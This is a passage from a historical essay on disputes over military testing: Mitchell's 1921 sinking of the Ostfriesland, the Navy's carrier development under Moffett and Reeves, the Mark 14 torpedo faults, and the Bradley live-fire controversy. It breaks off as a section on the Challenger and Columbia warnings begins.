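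Before the tests, Mitchell told his pilots that "the whole future of our force" depended on the results, according to the Wisconsin Veterans Museum's *The Admirals Wept*. The first day's bombs started leaks in the *Ostfriesland*, and by noon on the second day its stern was five feet lower in the water. Eight Army bombers, each carrying one 2,000-pound bomb, were ready to take off when Johnson ordered them to bring no more than three of the bombs. Mitchell sent all eight planes. He told the Navy that they would keep attacking until they scored the two direct hits he was entitled to, and got no answer. One plane dropped out, and the others began bombing at 12:18. The *Ostfriesland* rolled over and sank at 12:40.

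Whether Mitchell broke the rules is a little more complicated than popular accounts such as *This Army Pilot Proved Airplanes Could Sink Battleships and Predicted Pearl Harbor* (2025) suggest. They say he dropped more big bombs than the Navy permitted, but the limit of three was a last-minute change to a written agreement, and he had not used up his direct hits because he hadn't made any. He clearly did defeat the inspections, however, by leaving no time for them. In May he had asked whether a bomb that exploded beside the ship would count as a hit and lead to an examination. Kurtz said that the board would decide, but that he thought there should be an examination. Mitchell therefore knew that the Navy wanted to inspect the kind of damage he was planning.

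### What the sinking proved

In the passage Johnson quotes, the board of observers called the airplane "a powerful weapon of offense" and noted that every ship the planes had attacked with live bombs had sunk. It also listed the conditions that had made the ships easier to sink. They were at anchor, with nobody aboard to repair damage and no anti-aircraft guns or fighters to protect them. A line of destroyers marked the route, the weather was good, and the planes bombed from low altitude.

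It is hard to say how much the missing crew mattered. According to *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the ship was far from watertight, and a competent crew could easily have contained the first day's flooding and would probably have survived the second attack too. This is plausible for the slow leaks of the first day but a guess for the 2,000-pound bombs, since the ship sank so quickly.

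The Navy tested planes against a moving ship that summer, but Mitchell declined to take part. Thirteen seaplanes had to find the old battleship *Iowa*, which was being steered by radio off the coast. They found it, dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet and hit it twice. Johnson points out that 15 of the 80 would have hit a ship with the *Ostfriesland*'s outline, and that near misses can sink ships too. Even so, this was the test most like a battle at sea, and the results were much less dramatic.

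Mitchell could fairly say that Leahy had been wrong and that a few big bombs could sink a battleship. The newspaper report *Bombs and Battleships* shows that Menoher, who was no friend of Mitchell's, told reporters the same thing. The Navy had reason to complain that it had lost much of its experiment. It never dropped the armor-piercing bombs or fired the long-range shells that it had planned to try on the ship's deck, and it didn't find out what a direct hit from a 2,000-pound bomb would do.

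Both sides made stronger claims. In August the Joint Army and Navy Board issued a report, signed by General John Pershing, the Army's chief of staff, that declared the battleship still "the backbone of the fleet." Mitchell wrote in his own report that if the Air Service could have attacked as it wished, none of the ships would have stayed serviceable for ten minutes.

### Headlines and a court-martial

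Menoher filed Mitchell's report away, and soon afterwards it appeared in the newspapers. Mitchell usually worked this way. He thought only public opinion or a disaster in war could change a military system, so he gave interviews, testified to Congress and behaved as if he ran the Air Service. Johnson recalled with some bitterness that naval officers thought seeking publicity was unprofessional, so Mitchell got good press while the Navy got bad press or none.

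For several years the publicity protected Mitchell. A week before the bombing tests, Menoher had asked Secretary of War John Weeks to dismiss him. Weeks was inclined to agree, but after seeing how the newspapers reacted, he reprimanded Mitchell privately instead. After the leak, Menoher said that either he or Mitchell had to go, and Weeks let Menoher go. The next chief, Major General Mason Patrick, was harder to pressure. According to Air Force Magazine, when Mitchell threatened to resign, Patrick walked him to the office where he could do so, and Mitchell backed down.

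Mitchell's term as assistant chief expired in March 1925, and Weeks did not renew it. Mitchell returned to his permanent rank of colonel and was soon in San Antonio, Texas, far from Congress. Many people saw this as punishment, and the posting probably was. The loss of rank is weaker evidence of punishment, because officers often lost temporary ranks after the war. Patrick had once dropped from major general to colonel.

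On 3 September 1925 the Navy's airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 of its crew. A Navy attempt to fly seaplanes to Hawaii had just failed. On 5 September Mitchell gave reporters a statement accusing the leaders of the Army and Navy of incompetence and of an "almost treasonable administration of the national defense." President Calvin Coolidge ordered Mitchell's court-martial.

The Army charged Mitchell under the 96th Article of War, which covered almost any conduct that harmed good order and discipline. The trial lasted seven weeks. Well-known airmen testified for him, but officers who had served in Hawaii testified that he was wrong to say the Army had no plan in 1923 for defending Oahu. The court decided that the truth of his accusations didn't matter to the charge. On 17 December it found him guilty and suspended him from duty for five years without pay. Coolidge reduced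 the penalty to half pay, and Mitchell resigned early in 1926.

An army can reasonably forbid a colonel to call his superiors nearly treasonous, whether or not the accusation is true. But Mitchell's court-martial was the most public hearing his evidence ever got, and the verdict didn't depend on that evidence.

### Moffett's bureau

Moffett started from a much better position. According to HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, Congress created the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics on 12 July 1921, nine days before the *Ostfriesland* sank. Moffett was its first chief. Two years earlier the chief of naval operations, Admiral William Benson, had broken up the Navy's aviation division and shared out its work. The new bureau gave naval aviation its own office again, with a budget and an admiral in charge.

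Moffett ran the bureau for twelve years. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, van Tol (1997), a naval officer, thinks this long tenure mattered a great deal. Admirals and members of Congress came to know and trust Moffett. He could protect officers whose experiments annoyed people, influence the promotion of young fliers, and spend steadily on small necessities such as engine starters and arresting gear without defending each one every year.

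Moffett also gained from the uproar Mitchell caused. After Mitchell's *Shenandoah* statement, Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study military aviation. Moffett testified before the board, whose members included Carl Vinson, a Georgia congressman on the House Naval Affairs Committee. The board advised against a separate air force. In 1926 Congress passed a law that allowed only officers qualified in aviation to command aircraft carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations (van Tol dates the law to 1925). Young officers could now take up flying without giving up hope of command. Older officers could qualify through an observer's course that taught them about flying without making them pilots.

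Moffett was wrong about large airships. He championed ones like the *Shenandoah*, and he died in 1933 when another of them, the *Akron*, crashed into the sea.

Moffett could be patient because he ran his own bureau and wasn't asking the Navy to give anything up, so it would be unfair to conclude that Mitchell should simply have behaved like him. Patrick is a closer comparison. He took over the Air Service as an engineer who couldn't fly, qualified as a pilot at 60, and won his fliers' respect without fighting the rest of the Army in the newspapers.

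### Twelve planes, then forty

The Navy's first carrier, USS *Langley*, was a converted coal ship with a top speed of 15 knots. Fairly junior officers did much of the work that made it usable. Kenneth Whiting had proposed converting a coal ship in 1918, and as the *Langley*'s executive officer he had every landing filmed so that fliers could study it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Lieutenant Alfred Pride taxied a plane onto a dummy deck ashore and into wires attached to weights in August 1921. Those tests led to the *Langley*'s arresting gear. *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (Hayes and Smith, 1994) describes Vincent Davis's theory that innovation comes from persistent mid-grade officers, and Whiting fits it well.

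At first the *Langley* carried about 12 planes and a few utility aircraft. Planes sat on the main deck, below the flight deck. The elevator between the two stopped about three feet too high, so a crane had to lift each plane onto it. Getting a squadron into the air took a long time.

Captain Joseph Reeves came from the Naval War College, where he had headed the tactics department. Sims, who supported naval aviation late in his career, had been the college's president and had insisted that its war games use real data. The college's officers simulated carrier battles on paper, using performance figures from fliers and from Moffett's bureau. The games suggested that a carrier's strength depended mainly on how many planes it could have in the air at once, and that it should strike first.

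In 1925 Reeves took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft, with the *Langley* as his flagship. According to Naval Gazing (2025), he began by telling his pilots that they had no coordinated tactics and didn't understand what their force could do. He then had crews park planes on the flight deck after each flight instead of sending them below. Moving the planes around the deck as needed was more work but avoided the elevator. The *Langley* could now carry 34 to 36 planes on the flight deck and six below.

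Reeves also drilled the crews for speed. On 9 August 1926, one fighter squadron made 127 landings. When the ship later ran into heavy mist, the same squadron landed 12 planes in 21 minutes, or one every 105 seconds, according to HistoryCentral. Planes burn fuel while they wait to land, so a carrier that lands them slowly can't safely have many in the air.

These methods soon reached the fleet problems, the Navy's large annual exercises. Commanders had been using the *Langley* cautiously, mostly for defense. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the ship, Reeves pushed his pilots and crews to the limit in the 1926 exercise to show that this approach was too conservative. That October, Lieutenant Commander Frank Wagner led a fighter squadron in almost vertical dives on the fleet's heavy ships as they left San Pedro, California. The crews knew when the attack was due but were still surprised.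 In April 1928 the *Langley* launched 35 planes in seven minutes for a mock attack on Pearl Harbor and achieved complete surprise.

van Tol describes a loop in which the war games shaped the exercises and the designs of new ships, and the results of the exercises went back into the rules of the games. A pilot's landing time could therefore affect the Navy's plans without the pilot having to persuade an admiral of anything. Nobody had to judge the pilot's character either, which had been so much of the trouble with Sims.

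### Whether the war proved Mitchell right

In 1958 an Air Force board recommended vacating Mitchell's conviction, but the secretary of the Air Force refused. He accepted that events had vindicated Mitchell's views on air power, but said this had no bearing on whether his conduct had been proper. Many popular accounts treat the vindication as complete. *100 Years Later* (Orr, 2021), written for a Navy museum, credits Mitchell with teaching the Navy's doubters that air power was the future of war.

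Mitchell was right about the main point in dispute in 1921, whether bombs could sink a battleship. The program for the Army-Navy football game on 29 November 1941 printed a picture of the battleship *Arizona* with a caption stating that bombs had not yet sunk a battleship. Eight days later Japanese planes sank the *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor. Mitchell had predicted in 1924 that a war with Japan would begin with an early-morning air attack there, and Army planners had called the idea unsound.

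But Mitchell expected the planes to come from island airfields, because he thought carriers were of little practical use for such an attack. The Japanese used six carriers. If the Navy had believed all of his prediction, it would have guarded against an attack from island airfields and might have built fewer carriers of its own.

The *Arizona* is an awkward example for the Navy's side too. It was a stationary ship in good weather, much like the *Ostfriesland*. The bomb that destroyed it was a converted naval shell, which went through the deck armor and set off a magazine. In 1921 the Navy had planned to drop armor-piercing bombs on the *Ostfriesland*'s deck, but Mitchell's seven bombs sank the ship first, so the Navy lost the chance to learn what such bombs would do. Nobody can know whether that test would have led to thicker decks or better-protected magazines.

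High-altitude bombing mostly failed against moving ships. At Midway in June 1942, Army B-17s bombed the Japanese fleet from high altitude and hit nothing, while Navy dive bombers sank four carriers. Johnson had heard that no high-flying Japanese plane ever hit an American warship underway, but the *Langley* is the exception. In February 1942, when it was serving as a seaplane tender, land-based bombers flying above the reach of its guns attacked it south of Java. The ship dodged the first two attacks, but the third hit it five times. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts that third attack among the most accurate of its kind in the war, so it is weak evidence against the general pattern.

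Dive bombers and torpedo planes did most of the damage to ships at sea. The Navy had a hint of this soon after the *Ostfriesland* sank, when its torpedo planes scored very well with dummy warheads against four battleships steaming at 17 knots. Few people remember that test, perhaps because no ship sank. Mitchell deserves some credit here, since he had asked for torpedoes in May.

Mitchell's broadest claim, that aircraft would make armies and navies obsolete, was wrong. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) calls the aircraft carrier the dominant naval weapon of the Second World War, and the United States had built 17 large ones by the end of the war.

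### Whether the publicity helped

van Tol gives Mitchell's campaign some of the credit for those carriers. He thinks that pressure from Mitchell and his supporters in Congress pushed the Navy to turn its ideas into working forces by the mid-1920s, and that the noisy argument over battleships made people think about what naval aviation was for.

Mitchell's campaign deserves only limited credit for the Navy's first carriers. Congress authorized the *Langley*'s conversion in July 1919, before the campaign had really begun. That summer the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior admirals, called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet," according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. The next two carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were available largely because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped work on two battle cruisers, leaving unfinished hulls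 that the Navy could convert.

Johnson, a participant rather than a historian, was the sternest critic. In his 1921 article, he warned that exaggerated claims were dangerous because they made the public think aviation was more advanced than it was, when it still needed carriers, airfields and more reliable engines. He didn't show that Mitchell delayed any of these.

The better argument that Mitchell could have set aviation back comes from Britain, which did what he wanted in 1918 when it merged its naval fliers into an independent Royal Air Force. The new service promoted officers who believed in strategic bombing. According to van Tol, this left the Royal Navy without senior officers like Moffett and Reeves to develop carriers. The Royal Navy also had little money and older ships, so the merger was not the only reason its carrier development suffered. Because Mitchell lost, the American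 Navy avoided such a merger and the harm it did.

On balance, Mitchell's publicity probably led the Navy to build up its aviation sooner, mainly by giving it a reason to act before someone took that aviation away. The methods that worked at sea came from the *Langley* and the war games. Mitchell's own goal, an independent air force, was not achieved until 1947.

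## Tests the responsible office would not run: torpedoes and the Bradley vehicle

The *Langley*'s fliers could time their own landings, so they soon found out which methods worked. American submarine crews had no such check on the Mark 14 torpedo, their newest weapon when the United States entered the Second World War. In exercises they fired it with a dummy head and set it to pass under the target, to avoid damaging the torpedo or the ship. For everything else they relied on the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, and on the bureau's station at Newport, Rhode Island. The station was part factory and part test site, according to the Navy's administrative history, *Bureau of Ordnance*.

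The Mark 14 had three serious faults. It ran too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead when a ship was close, often fired early or not at all. Its contact exploder, meant to work on impact, tended to fail when the torpedo hit squarely. The Navy took about two years of war to correct all three.

In the 1980s an Air Force colonel, James Burton, had a similar argument with the Army about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored infantry carrier. In both cases the responsible office had run many tests, but few could have revealed the fault that worried its critics.

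### How each fault hid the next

Much of what follows comes from the bureau's own history, Rowland and Boyd's *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*. Rowland and Boyd worked almost entirely from the bureau's files, and its two wartime chiefs read the manuscript, so the book's criticisms of the bureau are rather more convincing than its excuses for it.

A torpedo holds its depth by sensing water pressure. The designers of the Mark 14 had moved the sensor toward the tail, where it misread the depth. The bureau had also raised the explosive charge from 507 pounds to 668, which made the nose heavier. Newport should have noticed the effect on depth, but its depth recorder was also in the wrong place and had the same error. It also tested with practice heads that were lighter than the new warheads. The station occasionally fired a torpedo through a net to check its depth from the position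 of the hole. When the net and the recorder gave different depths, the testers trusted the recorder, because a net doesn't hang straight in a current.

A warning had come in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off Coronado, California, failed to work properly. Many had hit the bottom, 90 feet down, and came up with mud on their heads. The bureau sent an officer, who gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

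The magnetic exploder reacted to the way a steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, so it could set off a torpedo beneath a ship, where there is no armor. The first torpedo to carry it sank an old submarine on 8 May 1926, and the bureau did not fire another at a real hull before the war. The bureau kept the device so secret that the fleet trained with a dummy version and didn't know the real one existed. In 1939 Newport reported that the exploder was going off early for no clear reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the bureau that the engineers weren't testing the device properly. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

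The contact mechanism was part of the same device. Its firing pin moved across the torpedo instead of along it, so a hard, square impact could jam the pin against its guides or slow it too much to set off the charge. Newport knew about the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but that spring was too weak for the faster torpedoes that followed.

Early in 1942 the bureau suggested setting torpedoes to run ten feet under a ship's keel. For a freighter whose keel was 20 feet below the surface, that meant a setting of 30 feet, but the torpedo actually ran at about 40. This was often too deep for the magnetic exploder to detect the ship or for an explosion to hurt it much, so captains saw a miss. When they corrected the depth, torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. The contact mechanism didn't get much use until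 the Navy switched off the magnetic feature, and then it failed too.

Two faults could also cancel out. Some torpedoes aimed at a ship's side ran underneath and exploded there, which damaged the enemy and made the weapon look better than it was.

### Why nobody believed the captains

In December 1941, Lieutenant Commander Tyrrell Jacobs of the *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes and hit nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. A torpedo that passes under a ship looks much like a badly aimed one, and Rowland and Boyd say people could easily blame a few such failures on erratic torpedoes or poor fire control.

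The bureau had some reason to suspect the crews' aim. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others in the same waters with the same equipment reported under 10%. Submarines made 40% of their attacks at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's course and speed. Some captains were clearly better than others, but this doesn't show that the torpedo was sound, because good captains would outscore bad ones even with a torpedo that failed half the time.

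The fleet's own figures misled the bureau further by making the torpedo look excellent. In 1942 submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes and believed they had sunk 211 ships. Japanese records later reduced this to 109, according to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*. Through a periscope, a torpedo that explodes early can look like a hit. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command told the bureau that only nine contact exploders had failed in more than 1,800 firings. Rowland and Boyd admit that this was untrue but point out that the figure came from the fleet, which had the best reason to complain about the torpedo.

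Captains came to believe that the bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss." Rowland and Boyd call the captains' belief only partly justified. They think the bureau was sincerely overconfident and wasn't trying to hide old mistakes.

### The net at Albany

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific in May 1942. In June his men hung a large fishing net across a bay at Albany, in Western Australia, and the submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes at it, unarmed but weighted to match live ones. Invention & Technology reports that the first two, set for 10 feet, tore through the net at 25 and 18 feet. The average error was 11 feet, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

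Three shots are a small sample, but the errors were large. The test also avoided two of Newport's mistakes by using torpedoes of the right weight and measuring their depth from the holes in the net instead of with the faulty recorder.

The bureau rejected the result and suggested that Lockwood save his torpedoes, which were scarce. He repeated the test instead. On 18 July the *Saury* fired five torpedoes at the net, and all ran deep. The bureau then tested the torpedo itself and got nearly the same result. On 1 August 1942 it told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran an average of ten feet too deep. It still didn't know why, but captains could now subtract ten feet from the setting.

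Rowland and Boyd don't mention Lockwood here. They credit that summer's net firings to an order from the commander in chief of the United States Fleet, who was responding to captains' complaints. They also say that nobody at Newport had suspected a defect. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, however, Newport had tested the Mark 14 in October 1941 and concluded that it ran four feet too deep, but the submarine commands weren't told. If so, the bureau withheld a partial warning two months before the war. The bureau did tell the fleet in January 1942 that the older Mark 10 ran four feet too deep. Few captains had yet fired a Mark 10 in combat, and the announcement caused no fuss.

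### Switching off the magnetic exploder

With the depth corrected, captains began to report early explosions. They estimated that about 10% of their torpedoes went off too soon. The bureau reviewed the same combat reports and put the figure at no more than 2%.

The bureau blamed parts of the exploder's generator, and before the end of 1942 it told Newport to redesign the device to run on batteries. It also proposed that torpedoes travel 700 yards before arming, instead of 450, but the Pacific commands rejected this. Lockwood and Admiral Ernest King supported a request for a simple, reliable exploder.

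By the spring of 1943 Lockwood commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor. He told a conference that if the bureau couldn't supply torpedoes that exploded, the Navy should design a boat hook for pulling the plates off enemy ships. *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal of 1941-43*, a popular account from War History Online, says that the remark was badly received but that the bureau agreed to study the exploder.

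On 24 July 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander in chief of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disable the magnetic feature. The submarines in the Southwest Pacific kept using it until the spring of 1944. Their commander by then, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, was an experienced torpedo designer, and he feared the idea would die if his boats gave it up too. By Rowland and Boyd's account, he wasn't satisfied with the device either. He hoped careful maintenance would keep it usable until the bureau improved it.

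Around the same time, the bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, sent Newport a scathing letter. He wrote that the station and the bureau could have done much of the testing years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device as standard unless it had passed a test under conditions as close as possible to battle.

### Fifteen torpedoes at one tanker

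On the day of Nimitz's order, the submarine *Tinosa* found the *Tonan Maru*, one of the largest tankers afloat. The submarine's captain, Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, fired 15 torpedoes. Rowland and Boyd give 12 known hits, while Walker's *Bad Torpedoes* says that only two torpedoes worked. If both figures are right, about ten torpedoes hit the tanker and did nothing. Walker also says that the first four torpedoes all failed, but Rowland and Boyd say that the first two groups both produced explosions and left the tanker crippled.

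Once the tanker had stopped, Daspit had nearly ideal conditions for an experiment. He could fire repeatedly at the same hull, and nobody could seriously blame his estimate of the target's speed. He also kept one torpedo to take home. Lockwood met him on the pier at Pearl Harbor, expecting a tirade. "I think Dan was so furious as to be practically speechless," Lockwood wrote later, in a passage quoted by HistoryNet.

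Lockwood's staff examined the last torpedo and found it in good condition. Within a month the submarine *Haddock* had a similar experience. It damaged a tanker with two hits, then fired 11 more torpedoes at it, none of which exploded.

Lockwood then ordered tests in Hawaii. His men fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped warheads with exploders but no live charge onto steel plates from 90 feet. The drops were a cheap way to reproduce an impact at torpedo speed, because an object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots and the Mark 14 ran at 46. The tests showed that a direct impact could stop the firing pin from working. A hit at 90 degrees, which a captain would consider perfect, was more likely to fail than a glancing one, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* explains. Until the Navy had a better pin, captains had to try for glancing hits, which reduced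 the number of duds.

The bureau was running its own trials in Chesapeake Bay, where it fired torpedoes at armor plates hung in the water and found the same problem. Its preferred fix was a stronger spring, while the submariners had made the pin lighter. The bureau adopted both changes. By January 1944 torpedoes were working well almost everywhere.

| Fault | What exposed it | Remedy | Time since Pearl Harbor |
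|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Net firings, June and July 1942 | Captains allowed for the error from 1 August 1942 | 8 months |
| Magnetic exploder fired early | Combat reports from August 1942 | Pacific Fleet switched it off on 24 July 1943, the Southwest Pacific in spring 1944 | 19 months; about 28 months |
| Contact exploder failed on square hits | *Tinosa*'s attack, then the cliff, drop and plate tests | Lighter pin and stronger spring, working well by January 1944 | 25 months |

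The bureau acknowledged the depth error within about two months of the first net test, and good contact exploders were in service about six months after the *Tinosa*'s attack. The argument over early explosions lasted nearly a year in the Pacific Fleet and longer in Christie's command. Nobody had found a test that could show whether the rate of early explosions was 2% or 10%, so an admiral had to settle the argument with an order.

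### What Burton wanted to shoot at

The Bradley carries an infantry squad, a 25-millimeter gun and anti-tank missiles. It replaced the M113, which the Army regarded as little more than a battlefield taxi. With the new weapons, soldiers rode beside a good deal of fuel and ammunition, and Burton wanted to know what would happen to the people inside when an anti-tank weapon hit the vehicle.

Burton worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he managed Joint Live Fire, a program begun in 1984 to fire Soviet weapons at American vehicles and aircraft. The most detailed account of the program is *Live Fire Testing* (1987), by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which refers to Burton only as the former program manager. At first, the Marine Corps opposed the program, the Army and Navy wanted more study, and only the Air Force agreed to it, with reservations. All four eventually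 joined on condition that they didn't have to pay for the targets.

The Army usually estimated a vehicle's vulnerability with computer models. These relied largely on data from 1959 trials in Canada and dealt poorly, if at all, with several of the ways a hit injures a crew. Burton wanted to fire real weapons at complete vehicles carrying live ammunition, fuel and hydraulic fluid. He also wanted to choose the points of impact at random from records of where hits had landed in combat, so that nobody could aim only at the strong parts of the vehicle.

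The armor testers first planned to use mostly targets with nothing flammable inside, measure how warheads went through the armor, and use models to estimate the rest. Burton's office rejected the plan. The Army then took the Bradley out of the joint program with the Defense Department's consent, arguing that it could test the vehicle sooner and on a larger scale and could supply its own Bradleys. The Army now ran the tests, though Burton's office kept the right to oversee them.

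### Sixty-eight shots

The Army fired 68 shots in the first phase, in 1985, ten at a fully loaded Bradley and the rest at other configurations of the vehicle and its components.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) concluded that the test results didn't give a realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability or of the casualties to expect. The conditions the Army had chosen made the Bradley look less vulnerable. The Defense Department official who monitored the tests, evidently Burton, had reported that most anti-tank weapons did considerable damage and that the stored ammunition was a major hazard to the crew. He also reported that the Army had avoided a total loss of the vehicle by aiming away from critical areas.

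The Army had given its answer on 28 January, when Burton and the Army's vice chief of staff, General Maxwell Thurman, testified to a House subcommittee. The blog post *regarding bradley fighting vehicle* (2023) summarizes the hearing. Thurman said that the Defense Department had approved the test plan, and that its officials and GAO had watched the tests. He said everyone agreed on the data but differed over what it meant. On shot 38, for example, Burton's side counted five casualties and the Army three, partly because they disagreed about whether a soldier with a burst eardrum is a casualty. Thurman pointed to the general sitting beside him, who had won the Distinguished Service Cross in Vietnam after bursting an eardrum in the same action.

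Thurman didn't deny that the Army had avoided certain shots. He said the Army already knew those shots would destroy the vehicle, so it didn't need to fire them. He also argued that random shots can't produce usable data.

His broader argument was that armor is only one of the things that keep a crew alive. GAO sets out the arithmetic that specialists use:

chance of losing the vehicle = chance the enemy engages it × chance of a hit if engaged × chance of a kill if hit.

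In GAO's example these are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.14. Live-fire tests measure only the last number. Halving the chance of a hit, by driving faster or hiding behind a hill, would help as much as halving the chance that a hit is a kill, and heavy armor might make the vehicle slower. Thurman was right about this, but he was defending the Bradley as a whole. Some Bradleys would certainly be hit in a war, and Burton had asked the narrower question of what would happen to the people inside.

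The claim that the Army already knew the answer is weaker. The Army may have known that a direct hit on the ammunition would destroy the vehicle, but it was less likely to know how often a hit elsewhere would set the ammunition off, which soldiers also needed to know. GAO found that tests on loaded targets had already produced several surprising results, which other methods might have missed.

### The case against Burton's tests

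Burton later wrote his own account of the dispute, which became a satirical film. Naval Gazing (2025) complains that the film caricatures his opponents to the point of slander. In one scene, Burton discovers that the ammunition inside a test vehicle contains sand instead of powder, which the film presents as cheating. Naval Gazing suggests that engineers could have been testing the ammunition separately. Sand also makes the vehicle less likely to burn, and a fire can destroy the evidence of where the fragments went. The blog also argues that firing at complete vehicles is very expensive and a poor way to gather data for improving them.

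GAO accepted part of this. Full-scale tests use up costly vehicles and yield limited information, though they cost very little compared with a whole weapons program. They also can't show precisely how often a shot would destroy a vehicle. If five of ten shots do, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

One weakness of Burton's random shots was that many would have landed in nearly the same place. Records of combat hits are also biased, because they leave out vehicles that nobody recovered, which may have taken the worst hits. But when testers choose every shot, outsiders can't easily tell whether they have gone easy on the vehicle, and the testers may not know either. In 1989 a National Research Council committee wanted a clear distinction between firing at fully loaded vehicles and firing at parts during design. Much of the quarrel came from treating the two kinds of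 test as alternatives, when an engineer would want both.

Burton was also harder on the Army's armor testers than on the group that tested aircraft. According to GAO, the aircraft testers told him it would be wasteful to destroy whole aircraft before studying the components, and he accepted this. The armor testers made essentially the same argument and lost. Their manager complained that Burton "dictated to" him almost daily. Burton admitted the difference but said it was justified because the aircraft group put fuel and explosives in most of its component tests, relied less on models, and had done good work of this kind before. Those reasons are sensible, but his trust in the testers clearly affected what he approved.

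### The suspension and Burton's retirement

The second phase of firing began in March 1986. Burton's office and the Army disagreed again about how to choose the shots, and in April the Army's chief of staff suspended the tests. They resumed in October, after outside scientists had recommended a method for choosing the shots. In November, a second GAO report titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) recorded the suspension.

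By then Burton was no longer in charge of the program. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that in March 1987 Senator David Pryor and Representative Mel Levine said the Air Force had forced him to retire for criticizing the tests. The Pentagon's inspector general had cleared the Air Force of any impropriety, but the two legislators called that report "incomplete and misleading" and asked for a congressional investigation. Burton also describes an earlier attempt to transfer him, though the evidence for that is mainly his word. GAO took no side on his departure. It observed that replacing the program manager seemed to have solved the problem of mistrust, and that the armor tests were still far behind the aircraft tests.

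### A law and a heavier Bradley

By this time Congress had held hearings, opened its own investigation and asked GAO for several reports. It made live-fire testing a legal requirement in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1987. One section of the act required live-fire tests of the Army's improved "high survivability" Bradley and of a second Bradley design, encouraged by the Defense Department, that was meant to minimize casualties.

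Another section covered new weapons in general. As passed, it barred a new armored vehicle or similar system from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until realistic tests were complete. Testers had to fire the weapons the system would probably face in combat at a target loaded with all the fuel and explosives it would normally carry. The law put the main emphasis on casualties among the users. It required tests early enough for designers to fix any flaws they revealed, and the program had to pay for the testing.

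The Bradley changed as well. Because of the test results, the Army decided to move the ammunition inside the vehicle, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). It planned to put reactive armor, which explodes outward against an incoming warhead, on about 600 vehicles, and eventually to refit 4,500 of an expected 6,800. The changes would bring the vehicle's weight to 65,000 pounds, GAO told Congress. By May 1990 the modifications also included more armor, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, changes to fuel storage and the fire extinguishers, and a 600-horsepower engine, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990).

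Burton can't take credit for all of this. Thurman had told the subcommittee that the Army was already spending on improvements, $23.6 million in 1986 alone, and that it had learned from the tests. But the decision about the ammunition, at least, followed from the test firing, and the ammunition was the hazard the monitoring official had singled out.

### Who controls the test

As an admiral, Lockwood had submarines, crews, torpedoes and a bay for testing, and he didn't need the bureau's permission to hang up a net. The bureau could dispute his measurements, as it had disputed Sims's reports four decades earlier, but when it rejected his first result, it couldn't stop him from repeating the test within weeks. The captains below him lacked his authority and resources, and their complaints had little effect until he became their sponsor.

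Burton could approve or reject test plans, but his program had no budget for tanks or carriers, and the services had no duty to lend him any. The Army could take the Bradley away from him and later suspend the firing. It also withdrew the M113 and the newest tanks from the program. The first of the twelve armor tests on his original schedule began in January 1987, almost two years late, and GAO expected the program to finish only six. Outside testers are in a weak position whenever they depend on the responsible office for what they want to test, whether it is a tank or an AI model.

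The 1987 law partly solved this problem. It made the services supply the targets for tests of new systems, though not for tests of those already in use. The Army had previously been able to put off a live-fire test and keep building the vehicle, but under the law it couldn't move a new vehicle to full production until the test was done.

But the Army still planned and ran its own tests, and it could comply with the law without learning much. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (July 1987) found that the new plan for the Bradley included too few shots from some likely weapons for the results to be statistically meaningful, and that the Army intended to analyze the results with its computer models.

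One part of the plan compared the standard Bradley with the improved version in 12 matched pairs of shots. GAO calculated that the result would be statistically significant only if the improved version did better in at least ten pairs. If the two versions were equal, this would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, so a pass would be good evidence of an improvement. A failure would be much weaker evidence that there was none, because a version that wins 70% of such pairs in the long run would win ten or more out of 12 only about a quarter of the time. The Army could have run this test honestly, with real weapons and loaded vehicles, and still have concluded that a useful improvement made no difference.

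The law also lets the secretary of defense waive the test for a system by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and it lets the president waive the test in wartime. Blandy's order to Newport had a purpose similar to the law's, but it was a bureau policy, so a later chief could have dropped it without telling anyone outside the Navy.

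## Engineers' warnings before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had one evening to try to persuade NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold the next morning. NASA launched, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. In January 2003, engineers had about two weeks to find out what damage a piece of foam had done to *Columbia*'s wing. They never got the photographs they asked for, and the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

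### A rubber ring in the cold

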